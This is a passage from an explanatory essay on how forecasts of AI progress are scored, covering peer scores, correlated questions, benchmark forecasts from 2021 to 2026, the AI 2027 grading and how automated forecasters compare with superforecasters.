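Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. They adjust for difficulty, because everyone faces the same question, but they also depend on who else is forecasting. A forecaster competing against people who have never seen the published curve could earn positive peer scores without predicting any better than the curve itself.

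Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period for which a question was due to stay open. If a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. A forecaster who says 90 per cent on a question that resolves YES after a tenth of the period averages 8.5 instead of 85. Without this rule, forecasters would gain by starting near 100 per cent and lowering their probability later, because questions about discoveries can resolve early only as YES.

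The zeros deal with early resolution on a single question, but a record of only resolved questions still over-represents short ones. Skill at forecasting the next ten days may not carry over to the next three years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises this problem about ForecastBench, a test of automated forecasters whose resolved questions mostly have the shortest horizons.

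### Many questions with one cause

Twenty related questions can provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose each asks whether a different benchmark score will pass a threshold next year, and all depend on whether a laboratory completes a much larger training run. The laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of completing the run. If it does, each question has a 90 per cent chance of resolving YES, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance.

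The correct probability for each question is 34 per cent, but either about 18 questions or about two will probably resolve YES. A forecaster who says 34 per cent for every question would have a Brier score of about 0.40 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and would look badly calibrated in both.

If every pair of n questions has the same correlation ρ, their average outcome varies as much as that of

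n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. In the example ρ is 0.60, so the 20 questions are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand of them would be worth 1.7. Metaculus lowers the weight of some highly correlated questions in its tournaments. A more reliable remedy is to collect questions from several years and with different causes.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that top human and automated forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts see the misses as "one big correlated failure" and expect forecasts to be less biased in future. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts slightly, works less well for AI than reasoning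 from a big idea such as scaling laws. Since the misses may all have one cause, counting them can't show which explanation is right.

### Forecasts of laws

Evaluators have formally scored few forecasts about scaling laws themselves. The best-documented examples, such as OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's loss, are single values from a team's own fit, so nobody can check their calibration.

The five particle-physics forecasts by Uslu and colleagues have a skill of 0.72, measured by absolute error against a constant guess at the median result. However, that baseline was chosen with hindsight, and all five errors come from one fitted curve, so they are not independent tests of scaling laws in general.

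More outcomes may become available for scoring forecasts. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and called on others to do the same. Forecasting platforms could use such figures to resolve questions about loss. Testing a scaling law would also require the model sizes, token counts or compute.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

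Forecasts of benchmark trends have the longer record. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and the MMLU exam. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for 5,000 dollars per question. Steinhardt describes the forecasts in Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*.

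Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, said that the 2022 result of 50.3 per cent on MATH was above their 95th percentile. The same participant complained that Hypermind limited the standard deviation of some forecasts, and gave a 40 per cent chance that a wider limit would have put the MMLU result inside their 90 per cent interval. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore have come from this limit. For 2023, a reader commenting on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* compared a median forecast of 83 per cent on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4 per cent.

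A broader tournament in 2022 had a similar result. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI and climate change. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, did about as well overall as experts in each subject. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress.

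Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which refers to the same survey.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low |
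| SWE-bench Verified, software | 88% | 81% | 7 too high |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 20 too low |

The best OSWorld score at the time of the survey was 24.5 per cent. The result was originally given as 66.3 per cent, and the later correction to 72.6 per cent doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 48 points, which gives the median forecast a skill of 0.74. A table of medians can't show whether individual forecasters gave suitable ranges.

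Survey respondents were less accurate about revenue, predicting about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

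A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so this apparent four-year miss is weaker evidence about programming ability than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, and 14 per cent would be about two. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the best of many models would do so more often. The forecast was still too low for the question as written.

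The institute's next relevant question was about METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some participants may have known the new figure.

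Early grading biases these two results, as it does for questions about discoveries. A forecast of the year's best score can be shown to be too low as soon as a higher score appears, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends.

In the panel's longer forecast, the median expert expects an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the May figure. If the 80 per cent horizon kept doubling every 196 days, METR's average since 2019 for the 50 per cent horizon, it would reach eight hours around the start of February 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implies a large slowdown, and this question will give a clearer comparison with a simple baseline than the one for 2026. Like the 2026 question, it concerns a benchmark trend, not a scaling law.

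### Why a share of predicted pace is not a proper score

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. Most of these measures were benchmark trends, compute or company finances, and none tested a scaling law.

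The calculation divides actual progress by predicted progress, so a higher figure does not mean a better forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, so progress was about a fifth of the predicted pace. If the scenario had predicted only 73 per cent, the same result would have been 250 per cent of the predicted pace.

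Measuring the distance from 100 per cent would not make the rule proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that progress is equally likely to be one unit or three. A prediction of two would be off by 50 per cent either way. A prediction of one would be off by nothing or 200 per cent, for an average of 100 per cent, while a prediction of three would be off by 67 per cent or nothing, for an average of 33 per cent. The forecaster would therefore do best by predicting three, the highest value they consider possible. The group uses the figure to adjust its own timelines, for which it is better suited, and not to rank forecasters.

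The 65 per cent figure also depends on how the group combines its measures. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and taking their median gives 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so the group prefers to average within categories first. This is a reasonable way to handle related questions, but someone else could choose different categories.

The results also depend on the starting point. The 80 per cent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory the group originally displayed, which contained an error. The scenario also scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low figure mostly reflected a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, not slower growth since then.

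The April 2025 trajectory faces a harder test at the end of 2026, when it reaches an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks. Getting there from the 3.1 hours measured in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months. In August the group reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

### Automated forecasters

AI systems now make probability forecasts too, and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the original version, which drew 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank. Some questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates others from regularly updated data such as share prices. Leading models in 2024 did only about as well as the median member of the public.

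In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and expected parity in late 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably reached parity. The extrapolation, which is another forecast of a benchmark trend, was therefore roughly right.

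The evidence for parity is that the differences between the systems and superforecasters are not statistically significant. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this reliance on old forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

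On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, and simply copying it is a harder baseline to beat than the human one. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that of 527 human and automated entries in August, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none scored better once the test allowed for the number of comparisons.

Metaculus runs live contests between AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals. In summer 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer contest. In a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, two AI systems were in first and second place in early September, according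 to *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The forecasting company FutureSearch claims to have found a scaling law for forecasting itself. For *Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, it collected 52,000 findings, such as dated events and official figures, from the reasons AI agents wrote for their forecasts. It then let two agents revise their own forecasts using relevant findings from libraries of increasing size. With the full library, the Brier score improved by 0.0166 for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.0022 for one built on Claude Opus 5, and neither agent's improvement had levelled off.

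The first improvement is large compared with the gap of 0.020 between the best model and superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025, although the questions differ. The second is small. FutureSearch argues that research limits accuracy more than reasoning does. It found that the final forecasting step, repeated on fixed inputs, accounted for only 22 to 29 per cent of the variance seen when it repeated the whole process.

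Under the six conditions set out earlier, this is only a candidate law. Library size is a measurable input, but FutureSearch reports no formula, no prediction for a larger library and no independent replication. The company sells forecasts and ran the test on its own agents and questions. The events had already happened. FutureSearch filtered findings by date, but any later information that slipped through would make the forecasts look better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, relays a similar warning from Metaculus about tests on resolved questions.

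Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to scaling laws. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a Metaculus contest that included questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, for which past figures are a good guide. Many questions about scaling laws are conditional, such as what a model's loss will be if someone trains it at a given size. Astral Codex Ten reports that in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts also said that telling a system to assume fast AI progress didn't correct its forecasts about AI, because the system raised every estimate without working out what the assumption implied.
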